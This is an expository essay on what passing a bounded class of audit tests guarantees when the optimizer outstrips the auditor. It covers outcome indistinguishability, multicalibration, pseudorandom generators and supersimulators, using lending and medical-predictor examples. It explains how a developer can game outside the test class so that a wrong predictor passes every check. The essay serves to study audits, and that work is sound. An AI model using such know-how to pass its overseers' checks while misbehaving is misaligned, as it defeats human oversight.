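# What passing a bounded class of tests guarantees when the optimizer is stronger than the auditor

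## Bounded tests and the pressure to pass them

An auditor checks a prediction algorithm by comparing its predictions with what then happened. The auditor can run only a limited set of these comparisons, because each one takes data and computing time. The algorithm's developer often has more of both, and usually has its own reasons to want a pass. Two literatures address what a pass guarantees under those conditions. One is in theoretical computer science, where researchers on algorithmic fairness borrowed the idea of indistinguishability from cryptography. The other began in monetary economics, with Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to break once somebody uses them for control.

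Our example is a lender with 1,000 loan applicants. For now, we treat them as the whole population, so there is no sampling error. We also assume that a score never changes anyone's chance of repaying, although real credit scores can, for instance by affecting the interest rate.

| Applicants | Number | Repay | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 800 | 680 | 85% |
| Self-employed, steady invoices | 50 | 45 | 90% |
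| Self-employed, other | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

A *predictor* is a function p that gives each applicant i a probability p(i) of repaying. Each loan runs only once, so it is not obvious what a score of 0.80 means for one person. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by using the scores to simulate outcomes. Each applicant's simulated outcome is "repaid" with probability p(i). The paper then asks whether anyone could tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones, much as researchers in pseudorandomness ask whether anyone could tell generated strings of bits from random ones.

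A *distinguisher*, or test, is an algorithm T that takes an applicant and an outcome and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). To accept is not to approve. All that matters is whether the acceptance rate differs between the two kinds of outcome. Write y for the real outcome and y′ for the simulated one. The *distinguishing advantage* of T against p is

Δ(T, p) = |Pr[T(i, y) = 1] − Pr[T(i, y′) = 1]|

Suppose the lender gives everyone a score of 0.80, and T accepts when the applicant is self-employed and repaid. T accepts 120 of the 1,000 real outcomes and, on average, 0.80 × 200 = 160 of the simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.04.

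A *distinguisher class* is the set of tests that a guarantee covers. A predictor satisfies *outcome indistinguishability* for a class A, with tolerance ε, when Δ(T, p) ≤ ε for every T in A. At ε = 0.02, the flat score fails if the class includes the self-employment test, but passes if the class contains only the test "repaid", which accepts 80 percent of outcomes whether they are real or drawn from the score.

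### Calibration, overall and within groups

A classifier can have a low overall error rate and still make many errors on a small group. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) describes a loan classifier that is correct for 99 percent of a majority group. The remaining tenth of the population is a low-income minority, of whom 40 percent would repay, but the classifier predicts that all of them will default. Its total error is only about 5 percent, yet it rejects everyone in the minority who would repay.

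*Calibration* is the requirement that a score can be read as a rate:

mean of y over applicants with score v = v, for every score v in use

The flat score passes because 800 of the 1,000 applicants with score 0.80 repay, but it is nearly useless. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that a predictor that gives everyone the average is always perfectly calibrated.

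*Multiaccuracy* starts from a stated collection C of groups and requires the average score to match the average outcome in each, up to a small error α:

|mean of y over S − mean of p over S| ≤ α, for every group S in C

The flat score averages 0.80 among the self-employed, but their repayment rate is 0.60, a violation of 0.20. This equals the earlier advantage of 0.04 divided by the group's one-fifth share of the population, and Dwork and colleagues prove that this relation always holds. The lender can correct the violation with a two-level score of 0.85 for the salaried and 0.60 for the self-employed.

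Matching averages still leaves room for nonsense inside a group. Say the lender gives self-employed applicants 0.90 if their application number is even and 0.30 if it is odd, with 100 people in each half, of whom 60 repay. The group's average score is 0.60, exactly right, so this lottery is multiaccurate. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced, rules it out by requiring calibration inside every group:

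|mean of y over members of S with score v − v| ≤ α, for every S in C and every score v

The formal definition exempts scores that only a very small fraction of the group receives. The even-numbered half has a score of 0.90 and repays at 0.60, a violation of 0.30. In *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference with two people whose outcomes are both fair coin tosses, and a predictor that gives one of them 0 and the other 1.

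Multiaccuracy corresponds to indistinguishability under tests that take only the applicant and the outcome, and multicalibration to tests that also take the score. In the 2020 paper, Dwork and colleagues prove that each notion can be translated into its tests and back, with the computation needed to run the tests roughly unchanged. A test's access level, which is how much of the predictor it may inspect, becomes important when the auditor can ask for more than scores.

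### Why the class has to stop somewhere

One reason not to require calibration in every possible group is the number of groups, since 1,000 people form 2^1000 subsets, a number with 302 digits. A more serious problem is that the predictor's scores would have to be nearly right person by person. Hu and colleagues note that if the class contains every possible distinguisher, the largest advantage equals the average distance between the scores and the true probabilities, so a small tolerance requires that distance to be small. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that no one can achieve this from a small sample of outcomes.

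Because repayment depends partly on luck, an auditor can always wait until the loans have run, group together everyone who repaid, observe a repayment rate of 100 percent, and accuse the lender of having scored these people too low. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore judge a predictor only on groups that someone could have identified efficiently from the data at hand. This restriction seems right, though it makes the guarantee depend on what "efficiently" means for a particular auditor.

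For a finite class of groups, the number of outcomes the learning algorithm needs grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, and under cryptographic assumptions every algorithm for the general problem needs time that grows at least as fast as some fixed power of that number. An auditor or lender can therefore have enough data to cover many groups but not enough computing time.

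Reducing the permitted error also requires more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how much more. The error ε is the gap between score and outcome rate, averaged over the scores in use and measured in the worst group. Plain calibration needs on the order of ε⁻² samples, while multicalibration needs about ε⁻³, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Going from an error of 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the data by roughly 1,000 instead of 100. The hard case in the proof is an ordinary one, with an outcome rate that rises along a single scale and a fairly small family of groups. If the number of groups is small and fixed, multicalibration no longer has this extra data requirement.

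### Goodhart pressure and the capability gap

Now suppose the lender is an *optimizer*, a party that selects the predictor to serve its own goals, such as profit. The *auditor* is whoever runs the tests and relies on their result.

*Goodhart pressure* is selection for a high score on a measure, which favours cases that score well without serving the measure's purpose. Goodhart's own examples came from monetary policy. The familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is Marilyn Strathern's (*Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a more exact version. Even if, in some reference population, a measure M correlates positively with V, the thing one cares about, the policy with the highest expected M may not have the highest expected V. Suppose a contractor delivers 100 candidate scores, and those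 that pass the audit also tend to be accurate for groups nobody tested. If the lender picks the most profitable of the passing candidates, that tendency is weak evidence that its pick is accurate for those groups.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimizing a measure can fail to improve its target. Selecting on a noisy measure partly selects for the noise. A relation between measure and target that held in the ordinary range may fail at the extremes. If the link between them is not causal, changing the measure may not change the target. Finally, someone who knows the measure may exploit it on purpose. Only the last of these requires an adversary, which fits the view in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) that the gap between measure and target is a property of the measure and widens with pressure, whatever the optimizer intends. Hébert-Johnson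 and colleagues give a lending example in which a learning algorithm that maximizes returns concentrates its effort where returns are highest and assigns the same low probability to everyone in a disadvantaged group.

Sources disagree about how much strong optimization of a proxy harms the developer's real goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the goal plausibly becomes negatively correlated with the proxy by default, and that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more cautiously that stronger optimization does not always harm the goal, and that the effect depends on the measure and the available choices. The more cautious view seems better founded for audits, because a class of tests determines in advance which quantities can drift.

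The *capability gap* is the optimizer's advantage over the auditor. What would close the gap depends on its form. The earlier two-level score gives all the self-employed 0.60, although the 50 with steady invoices repay at a rate of 0.90. Suppose the lender knows about the 50 and the auditor does not.

The optimizer may simply have more computing power. Both parties have the same files, and the pattern that distinguishes the 50 is in them, but finding it takes more computation than the auditor can do. Faster machines would close this gap.

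The advantage may instead be in data. The auditor has the right test in mind, "steady invoices and repaid", which accepts 4.5 percent of real outcomes and 3 percent of simulated ones. In a sample of 400, that means about 18 real acceptances where the simulation predicts 12. If the score were correct, a count that high would still occur about 6 percent of the time. A lender with 40,000 past loans would see about 1,800 where the simulation predicts 1,200, a gap too large to plausibly be chance.

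The lender may instead know something the auditor doesn't, because the auditor's files have no column for invoices. In that case, faster machines and more rows of data don't help. Dwork and colleagues make the general point that even very powerful tests may miss a difference when individuals are poorly described, and that a richer description, sometimes easy to obtain, can expose it.

### What a pass covers

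Suppose an optimizer with a capability gap in its favour chose p, and the auditor has established that Δ(T, p) ≤ ε for every test T in the class A. The central question is what the auditor now knows.

For the tests in A, the auditor knows exactly what the inequality states. It relates the predictor to real outcomes and doesn't depend on who built the predictor, how or why. Goodhart pressure therefore can do almost nothing to make a pass misleading. If the two-level score passes the test for the self-employed, they repay at about the average rate the score predicts for them, however hard the lender worked to pass.

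The inequality implies nothing about tests outside A. The two-level score is perfectly multicalibrated for the salaried, the self-employed and the population as a whole, yet it is 0.30 too low for 50 good borrowers. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this consequence. Their constructions show that one can learn an incorrect model that no efficient inspection detects. An optimizer that causes a violation on a test outside A is *gaming outside the class*. In the example, one more test would expose the violation, but no test the auditor could run would expose violations on some other groups.

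The guarantee depends on setting a tolerance ε that suits the size of the groups. The invoice test has an advantage of 0.045 − 0.030 = 0.015 against the two-level score, so an auditor with ε = 0.02 would pass the score even when using the right test. To hold the average error to α in groups as small as a fraction γ of the population, the auditor must set ε to α × γ. For an error of 0.10 in groups of 5 percent, ε is 0.005.

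The other condition concerns the word "established", because the guarantee is about the population and a real auditor has only a sample. If the lender had the same sample first, it can fit the score to those people, and a pass is then poor evidence about next year's applicants. *Why machines will still not rule the world* describes the same failure in AI benchmarks whose items leak into the training data. If the outcomes are fresh and the auditor fixed the tests beforehand, a sample on the order of log(number of tests)/ε² is enough for all the tests at once. That argument fails when the results of earlier tests influence later ones. The multicalibration algorithm itself works that way, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had to use differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence a result, to reduce the amount of data it needs.

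The ten cases that follow differ in whether the optimizer or the auditor is stronger, which of them moves last, and where the violation lies. The violation may be where no test in the class can detect it, or in the decisions people later make from a passing score.

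## Pseudorandom generators and simulators

The idea that fairness researchers borrowed from cryptography is easiest to see in a *pseudorandom generator*. This is a deterministic function G that stretches a short random *seed* of d bits into a longer string of m bits that looks random. Vadhan (2012), in the chapter *Pseudorandom Generators* of his monograph *Pseudorandomness*, makes "looks random" precise with tests. Each test is a circuit, a network of logic gates that reads a string and returns 1 or 0, and its *size* is the number of gates. G *fools* all tests up to size t, with tolerance ε, if every circuit T of size at most t satisfies

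|Pr[T(G(seed)) = 1] − Pr[T(random string) = 1]| ≤ ε

The left side is the distinguishing advantage from the lending example, with generated strings in place of simulated outcomes and truly random strings in place of real outcomes.

### A generator with a 20-bit seed

Suppose G turns a 20-bit seed into 40 bits. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 seeds, so G can produce at most that many of the about 1.1 trillion 40-bit strings. A test can run G on every seed and accept a string if it matches one of the outputs. This test accepts every generated string and at most one in a million random ones, so its advantage is almost 1.

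The same test works against any generator whose output is longer than its seed. So no generator fools all tests, and the guarantee can only cover tests up to some size t. A longer seed makes this particular test slower. With a 128-bit seed, a machine that tried a trillion seeds per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all.

But a long seed does not protect against tests that need less computation. Consider a generator that prints its seed twice. A test that reads only one half of the output has no advantage, since each half is perfectly random. A test that checks whether both halves start with the same bit needs only a few gates, and it accepts every generated string but only half of the random ones, which gives it an advantage of 0.5.

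Before this definition existed, people checked generators against a fixed battery of statistical tests, such as whether zeros and ones are about equally common. Vadhan notes that passing these tests did not guarantee a generator would work in other applications, and that most classical generators, including the kind in the standard C library, fail in some applications.

A generator can pass many tests while producing only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. Suppose any 1,000 tests on 40-bit strings are fixed, with a tolerance of 0.01. Someone then draws 65,536 strings at random, stores them in a table, and uses a 16-bit seed to pick one. By a standard bound on sampling error, the table passes all 1,000 tests with probability above 99 percent, although it contains fewer than one in 16 million of the possible strings. The person making the table doesn't need to know the tests.

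Vadhan uses the same kind of counting to prove that good generators exist. The table only needs to grow with log(number of tests)/ε², the same expression as the auditor's sample size earlier, so a table of manageable size can fool every circuit up to a given size. But the proof doesn't give an efficient way to compute such a table, and most of the theory concerns generators that can be run in practice.

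### The hybrid argument

An encryption system uses its generator many times, so a guarantee about one string is not enough. If G fools all tests of size t with tolerance ε, then a test of size t that reads k independent outputs at once has an advantage of at most kε. The proof is a *hybrid argument*, which replaces the generated strings with random ones, one at a time. Here is an example with three strings and a test T.

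| Strings that T reads | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| generated, generated, generated | 0.62 |
| generated, generated, random | 0.60 |
| generated, random, random | 0.53 |
| random, random, random | 0.50 |

The three steps add up to the total difference of 0.12, so at least one of them must be 0.04 or more. Here, replacing the middle string changes the acceptance rate by 0.07.

The other two strings still vary from run to run, but 0.07 is an average over their possible values, so some particular pair of values gives a difference of at least 0.07. Building that pair into the circuit produces a test that reads a single string, is no larger than T, and has an advantage of at least 0.07. If G fools all tests of T's size with a tolerance of 0.03, no such test can exist, so T cannot exist either.

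The argument lets guarantees compose because the errors only add up. But the tester must have the right values built in, which is why the definition allows circuits to contain any fixed data. Vadhan points out that the direct analogue is false for ordinary programs without such data, and that one has to assume the tester can efficiently generate samples of both kinds. The bound guarantees nothing once kε reaches 1.

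The hybrid argument, applied to the bits of one string, reduces all tests to next-bit prediction. Suppose no circuit of size t, given the earlier bits of an m-bit string, can guess the next bit correctly with probability above 1/2 + ε. Then no circuit of about that size can distinguish the string from a random one with an advantage above mε. A test that could do so would yield a predictor that guesses the next bit at random, fills the remaining positions with random bits, runs the test, and keeps the guess if the test classifies the result as non-random, or flips it otherwise. For 40 bits and an ε of 0.001, the advantage is at most 0.04.

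*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026) applies the argument to audits whose tests read several labelled cases at once, replacing the real labels with simulated ones. The argument then requires the simulated labels to fool every test that results from fixing all the cases except one.

Suppose an investor buys loans in bundles of 20 independent borrowers, and the auditor has established a tolerance of 0.005 for single loans. A test on whole bundles then has an advantage of at most 0.10, provided the auditor's class contains every single-loan test that comes from fixing the other 19 loans. A class of all circuits up to some size contains these tests, but a short list of groups usually doesn't, and passing then guarantees nothing about bundles.

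### Generators weaker and stronger than their tests

In cryptography, honest users run the generator, so it must be fast, but the attacker who runs the test may use far more computing time than they do. A *cryptographic* generator therefore runs in some fixed polynomial time, say m², but must fool tests of every polynomial size, including m³ and m^100, once m is large enough.

Nobody has proved that such generators exist. A proof would also prove that P ≠ NP, the central open conjecture in the theory of computation. Researchers have proved that cryptographic generators exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large numbers is a candidate, because no one knows an efficient way to recover the factors.

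*Nisan–Wigderson* generators, named after Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson, are instead used to remove the randomness from an algorithm whose running time is known. Suppose the algorithm errs with probability at most 1/3 when its bits are truly random. With its input fixed, the algorithm is a test of the bits it uses. If the generator fools tests of the algorithm's size with tolerance 1/8, the probability of error with generated bits is at most 1/3 + 1/8 = 11/24, below one half. Running the algorithm on the generator's output for every seed and taking the majority answer therefore always gives the right answer.

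Whoever does this already needs a run on every seed, so a slow generator adds little computation. The generator may take more time than the tests it fools. Allowing this makes a different and apparently weaker assumption sufficient. It is that some function f, computable in exponential time, is so hard that circuits of size s can barely do better than guessing its value on a random input. The generator applies f to many overlapping selections of the seed's bits, chosen so that any two selections share at most a few bits. If it outputs m bits and the maximum overlap is a, it fools tests up to size s − m·a·2^a. For 1,000 output bits and an overlap of 10, the subtracted term is about 10 million gates, so a function that is hard enough for circuits of 20 million gates gives a generator that fools tests of nearly 10 million.

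The difference between the two kinds is plain in a generator that Vadhan describes, which prints its whole seed x followed by the single bit f(x). As a cryptographic generator it would be useless, since an attacker could read the seed, run the generator again and compare the last bit. Here the test sees the seed too, but it is too small to compute f. (It also can't safely reuse its output as a new seed, as a cryptographic generator can, because it would print f(x) twice.)

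This last generator is nearly a model of the lender's problem. Let x be an applicant's file and f(x) the outcome of the loan. The file determines the outcome, yet a predictor that scores everyone 0.50 passes every test up to the size that the generator fools.

### The regularity lemma

Real outcomes are rarely coin tosses, so a useful simulator has to imitate more than uniform randomness. Let g(x) be the true probability of the outcome for someone with file x, and let g be as complicated as one likes. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, prove that a fairly simple function h can always stand in for it. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, state the result for circuits as follows:

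For every g, size s and tolerance ε, there is a simulator h of size O(s/ε²) such that no test of size at most s has an advantage above ε in distinguishing between outcomes drawn from g and outcomes drawn from h.

The notation O(s/ε²) means at most a constant multiple of s/ε². For tests of 1,000 gates and a tolerance of 0.1, s/ε² is 100,000. The bound doesn't depend on the complexity of g. The name *regularity lemma* comes from graph theory, where Szemerédi's lemma shows that any large, dense graph can be divided into a few parts with random-looking connections between them.

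The factor 1/ε² comes from the number of corrections needed to build the simulator. Whenever a test still detects a difference between h and g, the construction adds a small multiple of that test to h, which brings h closer to g by an amount on the order of ε². The initial distance is bounded, so the corrections stop after at most about 2/ε² rounds. The simulator contains up to that many tests, so it is larger than any one of them. In the terms of the lending example, it is a multiaccurate predictor. The next case covers how to find the failing tests from data.

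A simulator that passes need not be accurate. For the hard function f above, h predicts 0.50 for everyone and is off by 0.50 each time. Trevisan and colleagues describe passing as meaning that the tests cannot distinguish the cases where h is too high from those where it is too low. They also show that when the outcomes are fully determined, any function in the test class has at least about half of h's average error. An auditor limited to that class therefore can't produce a much better predictor than one that passes, although somebody with more computing power might.

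Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala (2026) prove in *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* that the difficulty of learning a function with a given class corresponds exactly to the least noise needed to make the function look random to that class.

### Why the simulator has to be larger

A simulator smaller than the tests it fools would be better, but Trevisan and colleagues argue that this is impossible in general. They fix a size s for the simulator and choose g at random from a family of hash functions, such as polynomials of degree somewhat larger than s. Any one circuit of size s is extremely unlikely to agree with g much more often than guessing would. There are few enough circuits of that size that, with high probability, none of them does.

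A somewhat larger circuit, however, can evaluate the polynomial and compute g exactly. When this circuit is the test, its correlation with g is 1 and its correlation with the simulator is at most 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1. So a test can distinguish the simulator from g almost completely while being larger than the simulator only by a factor polynomial in the input length. A cryptographic generator is not subject to this limit because it imitates a single simple target, uniform random bits, whereas the lemma has to cover every g.

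Hu and Vadhan (2025) observe in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* that the extra size doesn't interfere with the lemma's uses in complexity theory and cryptography. In an audit, the extra size corresponds to a developer having moderately more computing power than the auditor. However complicated reality is, some predictor of that size passes all the auditor's tests.

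### Supersimulators

Dwork and Tankala show in their 2026 paper, which supersedes *Supersimulators*, that simulators can nonetheless be much smaller than the tests they fool, if their size isn't chosen in advance. For every target g on n-bit inputs, every k and every ε, there is a size s and a simulator of size at most s, which they call a *supersimulator*, that fools all tests of size up to s^k. With k = 2 and s = 10,000, for example, a simulator with at most 10,000 gates would fool tests with up to 100 million gates.

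The impossibility argument depends on fixing s first and then picking a g that is hard for that s, since the degree of the polynomial grows with s. The new theorem fixes g first and allows s to depend on it.

Suppose a hash function g of this kind takes about 10^12 gates to compute, and let k = 2. A simulator with 10,000 gates can pass by outputting 0.50 everywhere, because tests of up to 10^8 gates are too small to tell g from coin tosses. A simulator with more than 10^12 gates can compute g exactly and pass every test. Problems arise only at sizes in between, and the theorem allows a simulator size outside that range.

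The proof shows that no target can cause trouble at every size. Start with a simulator of size about n. If it doesn't fool all tests of size n^k, add the failing test to it, as in the regularity lemma. The simulator now has size about n^k and has to fool tests of size n^(k²), and so on. Each failure still reduces the distance to g by an amount on the order of ε², so there can be at most about 2/ε² failures, and at some point the simulator passes. The size s therefore lies between n and

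n^(k^O(1/ε²))

This limit is the same for all targets, which makes the theorem useful in proofs. However, for k = 100 and ε = 0.1, Dwork and Tankala give an upper limit of n^(10^300). A circuit of at most about 2^n gates can compute any yes-or-no function of n bits by looking up the answer, and 2^n is smaller than n^(10^300) until n reaches roughly 10^303. For inputs of any realistic length, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing that a lookup table wouldn't provide, although the process may stop much earlier for a particular target.

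A test sufficiently larger than the simulator h can compute the score h(x) and then check whether people with that score have the outcome at the right rate. Dwork and Tankala note that a supersimulator is therefore also calibrated, after rounding, if it fools tests modestly larger than itself, and multicalibrated if the tests are slightly larger still. The existence of supersimulators was already implicit in the 2020 paper on outcome indistinguishability, in the version where tests may read the predictor's code and so must be larger than the predictor.

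The theorem implies that a wrong predictor can pass even tests much larger than itself, so running such tests does not guarantee that an auditor will catch it. But the theorem limits only the size of the finished predictor. To build one this way, the developer has to search for failing tests of size up to s^k at every round. That search can take much more computation than the predictor does, so the capability gap that matters is between the auditor and the developer.

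### From generators to audits

The mathematics is the same in cryptography and in an audit, but the parties have different roles.

| Setting | Who makes the object | Who tests it | Who moves last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Honest users | An attacker, with any feasible test | The attacker |
| Removing randomness from an algorithm | Whoever runs the algorithm | The algorithm itself | No opponent |
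| Audit with announced tests | A developer who wants a pass | An auditor with a list | The developer |

In encryption, the attacker knows how the generator works and then picks a test. The definition allows for this because it covers every test up to the size bound. In an audit with announced tests, the developer knows the tests and then picks the predictor. This order makes no difference for the tests on the list, but it matters a great deal for other tests. For example, if each listed test reads only one half of the output, a developer can easily pass them all with a generator that prints its seed twice.

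An auditor can move last by choosing the tests after the developer has submitted the predictor, but passing randomly chosen tests supports a claim only about most tests in the class. Suppose the auditor draws 20 tests at random from a large class. A predictor that fails a tenth of the class passes all 20 with probability 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, and one that fails a single test in a million will almost certainly pass. To get the cryptographic guarantee, which covers every test in the class, the auditor has to search for the test on which the predictor does worst, and may not have enough computing time to do so.

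Cryptographers base their guarantee on a proof rather than on test results. They prove that any successful test would break a hardness assumption, such as the difficulty of factoring, and many people have publicly tried to break those assumptions. An audit that relies on a short list of tests has neither such a proof nor a comparable record of public attempts to support it. It resembles the old batteries of statistical tests, except that the developer may have had access to the tests while building the predictor.

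An auditor can enlarge the class by requiring a predictor to pass all tests up to a stated size, instead of only those on a list. The regularity lemma shows that a predictor meeting this requirement always exists and is not much larger than the tests, so the developer can't object that the requirement is impossible to satisfy. The auditor still needs a way to check whether a given predictor meets it.

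I think a difference in what counts as harm is harder to repair.

In encryption, a pattern does damage only if somebody finds it, so one that nobody can feasibly find is harmless. The theme of Oded Goldreich's *Pseudorandom Generators: A Primer* is therefore that "indistinguishable things should be considered as if they were identical". The 50 self-employed applicants with steady invoices are a counterexample in lending. If the lender refuses them because their score is too low, they lose their loans whether or not any auditor could have found the error. A class of tests that includes everything the auditor can compute would be enough if the auditor were an attacker, but it doesn't protect these applicants.

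The use of generators to remove randomness carries over better. The generated bits only have to work for one known algorithm, and that algorithm determines the size of the class. Similarly, if someone uses a predictor for a purpose that corresponds to a test in the class, they can treat simulated outcomes as real ones. Suppose a bank wants to forecast how many of the 1,000 applicants are self-employed and will repay. If the class contains that test and the tolerance is 0.005, the forecast is off by at most 5 people on average, even if the lender designed the score only to pass the tests.

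## A medical board audits a survival predictor

The tests an auditor can run depend partly on how much of the predictor the developer reveals. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a medical board auditing a program that estimates whether patients will be alive five years after a treatment. The board receives historical patient files, each with either the patient's real outcome or a simulated one drawn from the program's score. The program passes if the board can't tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones.

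Suppose 1,000 patients had the treatment:

| Patients | Number | Alive after five years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| Late stage | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

### Four levels of access

At every level of access, the predictor passes if no test in the class has an advantage above ε. The levels differ in what a test T receives besides the file i and the outcome y.

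| Level | The test on a real outcome | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| No access | T(i, y) | Nothing |
| Sample access | T(i, y, p(i)) | This patient's score |
| Oracle access | T^p(i, y) | Scores for any files the test submits |
| Code access | T(i, y, ⟨p⟩) | The full code of the predictor, written ⟨p⟩ |

Each level is at least as strong as the one before, because a test that sees the score can ignore it, a test that can query the predictor can get the score with a single query, and a test that has the code can run it to answer any query.

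With no access, the board sees files and outcomes but no scores. It can still catch a program that gives everyone 0.60, because the test "late stage and alive" has an advantage of 0.12. The lender's flat score was caught in much the same way, with the self-employment test.

With sample access, the board can detect errors that cancel out within a group, like those in the lender's lottery by application number. Suppose the program gives late-stage patients a score of 0.50 at one hospital and 0.10 at another, with 200 patients at each, although 30 percent survive at both. If none of the board's tests use the hospital, the board needs to see the scores to detect these errors. The test "late stage, score 0.50 and alive" accepts 6 percent of the real files and 10 percent of the simulated ones.

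With oracle access, the board can submit any file, including files for invented patients. Suppose every early-stage patient has a score of 0.80, and the board resubmits each file with ten years added to the patient's age. For 100 of these patients the score goes up, which makes little medical sense. Only 60 of the 100 survive, compared with 420 of the other 500. The test "early stage, score rises with age, and alive" accepts 6 percent of the real files and 8 percent of the simulated ones. Without queries, the board could have picked out these patients only if its tests happened to reproduce how the program works.

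A strange answer to a query matters only if it helps to distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones, so a program can give absurd answers about files that no real patient has and still pass.

The timing of the queries also matters. Suppose the board may query the program freely before it sees the first test case, but can keep only a t-bit note of what it learns. Dwork and colleagues prove that this board detects nothing that sample access would miss, provided the sample-access class contains a version of each test for every possible note. A 20-bit note multiplies the number of tests by about a million but makes none of them larger. Oracle access is therefore more powerful only because the board can choose queries in response to the patient at hand, which it can't do if the developer just runs a prepared list of cases.

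Code access lets the board read the program. Suppose the code replaces a missing kidney test result with a normal value, and 50 early-stage patients have no kidney test on file. Each of them gets a score of 0.80, but only 25 survive. The test "the code fills in a value for this patient, and the patient is alive" accepts 2.5 percent of the real files and 4 percent of the simulated ones. Reading the code makes the fault easy to see, though the board could also have found it with oracle access by blanking out one field at a time, if anyone had thought of it.

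At this level, a test must be large enough to run the code it reads, so the size limit on tests has to grow with the length of the program's code. A fixed limit is enough at the other levels.

### Why scores turn multiaccuracy into multicalibration

A no-access test can do only four things with a given patient. It can accept both outcomes, accept neither, accept only survival, or accept only death. If it accepts both or neither, replacing the real outcome with a simulated one changes nothing. Let δ(i) = T(i, 1) − T(i, 0), which is 1 if T accepts only survival, −1 if T accepts only death, and 0 otherwise. Let p*(i) be the patient's true probability of survival. The difference between the two acceptance rates is then

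D = mean of (p*(i) − p(i)) × δ(i)

and the distinguishing advantage is D without its sign. So all that a no-access test can measure is the average error of the scores over some patients, minus the average error over some others. Suppose the average score is within ε/2 of the average outcome among the patients for whom T accepts survival, and also among those for whom T accepts death. Then T's advantage is at most ε. In the other direction, the test "in the group and alive" checks the average for any group, as in the lending example. That is why no access corresponds to multiaccuracy.

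With sample access, T can also treat members of the same group differently according to their scores. It can therefore check slices such as "late stage with score 0.50", and multicalibration requires the outcome rate to match the score in every such slice.

Slices are smaller than groups, so the board needs a stricter tolerance, one strict enough for the smallest slice that counts. Dwork and colleagues round the scores to m values and show that a tolerance of α²γ/m guarantees multicalibration with error α, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. For an error of 0.10, groups of at least 5 percent and ten possible scores, the tolerance is 0.00005, compared with 0.005 for multiaccuracy. The number of files needed to check a fixed list of tests grows with 1/ε², so a tolerance 100 times smaller requires about 10,000 times as many files.

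The definition of multicalibration is strict about small slices so that random scores can't satisfy it. Dwork and colleagues point out that if the permitted error were proportional to 1 divided by the slice's share of the population, a developer could pass by giving each patient one of 1/α scores at random. With α = 0.01, each of the 100 scores would go to about 1 percent of patients, and the permitted error in each slice would be about 0.01/0.01 = 1, which allows any error.

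### The audit-and-update algorithm

Dwork and colleagues give a procedure that builds a passing predictor at any of the four levels. It starts by giving everyone a score of 0.50 and runs every test in the class against the current predictor. If some test has an advantage above ε, the procedure adds (D/2) × δ(i) to every patient's score, sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1, and runs the tests again. It stops once no test has an advantage above ε.

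Suppose ε = 0.1 and the class has only two tests, "early stage and alive" and "late stage and alive". At the start, D is 0.48 − 0.30 = 0.18 for early-stage patients and 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08 for late-stage patients. The procedure adds 0.09 to the early-stage scores, which reduces their D to 0.126. This is still above 0.1, so the procedure adds another 0.063. Both advantages are then below 0.1 and the procedure stops, with scores of about 0.65 for early-stage patients and 0.50 for late-stage patients.

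The true rates are 0.80 and 0.30, so this predictor passes while overstating the survival chances of late-stage patients by 20 percentage points. A tolerance of 0.1 is very loose. With ε = 0.01, the late-stage average could be off by at most 0.025.

The number of rounds has a limit because each update brings the scores closer to the truth. Measure the distance by the mean squared error, the average of (p*(i) − p(i))². Expanding the square shows that an update reduces it by at least

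D × mean of (p*(i) − p(i)) × δ(i) − (D²/4) × mean of δ(i)²

The first mean is D and the second is at most 1, so the reduction is at least D² − D²/4 = 3D²/4, which is more than 3ε²/4. Cutting scores off at 0 and 1 never increases the error. A starting score of 0.50 is off by at most 0.50, so the squared error starts at no more than 0.25. The procedure therefore stops within 1/(3ε²) rounds, or 33 rounds for ε = 0.1. Running it doesn't require knowing p*, because the updates use only the test results.

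The same proof covers oracle and code access. In each round the tests query the current version of the predictor, so the procedure isn't circular even though the final predictor doesn't exist yet. The procedure stops if the current version passes, and otherwise the failing test gives an update towards p*.

The limit of 33 rounds of complaint and correction applies only if the developer makes exactly this update. A developer with other goals could fix the reported group by shifting the error to another group, and then the argument no longer guarantees any progress.

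The procedure also uses a lot of data. Each round needs on the order of log(number of tests)/ε² files. Because the results of one round determine the next predictor, the simplest safe approach is to use fresh files every time, which brings the total to about log(number of tests)/ε⁴. Each new file with a real outcome takes five years to complete. Searching for a failing test can also take too much computation, which the next case discusses.

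### What each level costs the developer

The procedure also limits how large a passing predictor needs to be. In the table, s is the maximum size of a test, measured in logic gates, q is the number of queries a test may make, and d is the number of bits in a patient's file. The last column sets the unspecified constants to 1.

| Access | Size of a passing predictor | With ε = 0.1 and q = 10 |
|---|---|---|
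| None or sample | O(s/ε²) | 100 × s |
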